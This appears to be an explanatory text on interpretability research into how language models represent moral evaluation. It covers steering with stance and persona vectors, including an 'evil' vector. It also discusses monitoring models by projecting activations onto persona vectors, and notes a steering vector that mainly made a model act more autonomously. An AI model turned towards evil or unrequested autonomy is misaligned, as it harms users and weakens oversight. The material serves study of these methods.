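| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain | The harvest after a season of severe drought |

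The normative pairs involve prudence, etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators gave them an average moral rating of 0.2, compared with 2.8 for the moral pairs.

Each phrase appeared in a prompt ending in "is" or "is morally". The model's evaluation of the phrase was the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "good" and "justified", minus that of 14 negative ones, such as "bad" and "wrong". Each pair's gap was the evaluation of the better version minus that of the worse version.

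Liga and colleagues computed a "stance direction" from half of the pairs by subtracting the average activation for unacceptable versions from the average for acceptable ones. They then added it to the last token of the other pairs, with random directions of equal length as a control. Three quarters of the way through the layers, adding the direction once at its full length raised the evaluation of both versions by 40 to 240 per cent of the gap between them, typically 70 to 150 per cent. For example, if the better version starts at 0.2 and the worse one at −0.2, a rise of 100 per cent puts them at 0.6 and 0.2, so the worse version ends up where the better one started.

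The same direction raised evaluations of moral, normative and descriptive pairs in all 14 models, with and without the word "morally". The paper is inconsistent about whether the anchors were normative pairs alone or both moral and normative pairs, but this does not affect the conclusion. The cosine between directions built from moral pairs alone and from normative pairs alone ranged from 0.72 to 0.94. A direction built from anchors about cruelty and kindness may therefore be almost the same as one built from anchors about careless and careful reasoning.

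The stance direction's effect is more certain than what it represents. Near the end of the model, the last token's activation already reflects the word the model is about to produce, so steering along the direction may partly just make the word "good" more likely and the word "bad" less likely. The experiment measured the model's evaluation from those two words and did not test whether steering would also change a longer explanation or a choice of action.

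Other evidence from the same models suggests that moral and non-moral evaluation share some components. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. In each model, Liga and colleagues had identified ten heads that affected moral verdicts. With "morally" in the prompt, disabling these heads removed a median of 23 per cent of the gap on moral pairs and 28 per cent on normative pairs. Without "morally", the heads contributed as much to phrases about winning or losing a raffle, where nobody's conduct is at issue, as to the normative pairs.

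### Information that a matter is moral

The models contained information about which standard applied. When given five examples followed by a prompt ending in "is a matter of", they favoured the annotators' standard, such as morality or manners, 81 to 92 per cent of the time. Liga and colleagues looked for this information in two ways and got different results.

Liga and colleagues first obtained a category direction by subtracting the average activation for normative phrases from the average for moral ones. Adding this direction to "is a matter of" prompts raised the probability of moral words by 6 to 39 percentage points in all 14 models. Adding it to prompts ending in "is" lowered the evaluation of every kind of pair, by 5 to 51 per cent of the gap, rather than strengthening moral judgements. They attribute this mostly to the negative tone of the moral content in their pairs. A researcher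 who contrasts moral texts with non-moral ones could thus obtain a direction that identifies moral subjects but also makes the model's evaluations more negative.

They also derived a direction for each standard from its words, by estimating which change in an activation would make the model more likely to produce those words. They could do this only in the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. Removing the moral direction, or swapping it for another standard's, reduced the gap on moral pairs by 2 to 11 per cent when the prompt lacked "morally". In seven of the eight models, the gap on other pairs shrank less or not at all. Information that a matter is moral therefore influences the verdict, but much less than the stance direction does.

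The ten heads show how information can be present without making a difference. A classifier could identify the standard from their output 83 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by guessing, and it did equally well with ten randomly chosen heads. Yet the ten heads contributed about the same share to moral verdicts as to other normative verdicts.

### Persona vectors

Anchor sentences describe conduct, but a researcher may want a direction for how the model itself behaves. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025, for traits that include "evil". Contrasting instructions replace the anchor sentences, as Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Steering at the Source*:

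1. Write five pairs of instructions, where one member of each pair induces the trait and the other suppresses it.
2. Have the model answer 20 questions under every instruction, which gives 200 responses.
3. Average the activations over the tokens of each response.
4. Subtract the average for the suppressing instructions from the average for the inducing ones.

A second model scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. These scores can identify responses that did not follow the instruction, which would otherwise weaken the contrast. A suitable question for "evil" is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, since evil and ordinary answers should differ clearly.

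The method requires the model to produce both kinds of response. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, built persona vectors for 53 traits in two models. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused to write evil responses, so there were none from which to extract a vector. A vector from a further-trained version of the model did induce the trait in the original, so the failure to extract a direction from the original did not show that it lacked one.

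Steering can also have a weak effect because a trait's score is already high. In both models, traits related to carrying out tasks, including "ethical", scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering, and steering added at most 10 points. Steering such a trait in the negative direction leaves more room for its score to change.

Izawa and colleagues steered two models with six persona vectors, including "evil". Steering towards a trait increased it, but made the text incoherent at lower strengths than steering away from it did. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by no more than 0.5 per cent for five of the six traits, even at strengths where the text was incoherent. A stable MMLU score therefore doesn't rule out damage from steering.

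Izawa and colleagues reduced the damage by steering only three attention heads in each model. The same three heads worked for traits as different as evil and humour, and they describe these heads as controlling style. The "evil" vector may therefore contain a general component for playing a character, especially since the contrasting instructions asked for neutral rather than good behaviour.

Researchers can also use a persona vector to monitor a model for a trait, by projecting the model's activations on the vector. A score that predicts behaviour is a useful warning, but it may not measure a cause. In Walsh and Barkett's data, wagers were 84 francs larger for each standard deviation increase in score. Controlling for the type of prompt reduced this difference to 5 francs, which could be due to chance. Within matched pairs, differences in score and wager had a correlation of only 0.07. Monitoring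 with a persona vector needs the same control, because prompts that tend to elicit evil answers may also share a subject or style.

### What a successful intervention proves

If adding a direction changes the output more than random directions do, and reversing it reverses the change, the direction influences the output at that layer and on those prompts. This doesn't show that the direction is the model's own concept. In the two-coordinate example, only the second coordinate affected the verdict, so adding any of (0, 2), (2, 2) or (−5, 2) has the same effect on the output, turning a bad verdict into a good one. We therefore can't tell from the output which vector, if any, is the right one. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that steering vectors are not uniquely identifiable.

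An effect on the intended trait also doesn't show that the vector is specific to that trait. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested five vectors for traits such as persistence and deference, and all five mainly made the model act more autonomously. The persistence vector raised persistence by 0.52 standard deviations and autonomy by 1.29, so a researcher who measured only persistence would have counted the vector as a success and missed its larger effect.

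The model may also represent the same concept elsewhere. It could use one direction when it completes "is morally" and another when it chooses between two actions, and a successful test of the first wouldn't rule out the second. For the same reason, intervening on a generating model doesn't provide direct evidence about a direction in a separate encoder, even if both directions were built from the same anchors.

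A stricter causal test would use sentences that separate conduct from pleasantness. While adding the direction, a researcher could ask the model whether a surgeon was right to amputate a patient's leg, and separately whether the operation was pleasant. A moral direction should change the first answer much more than the second. Liga and colleagues' results suggest that an ordinary good–bad direction would change both answers.
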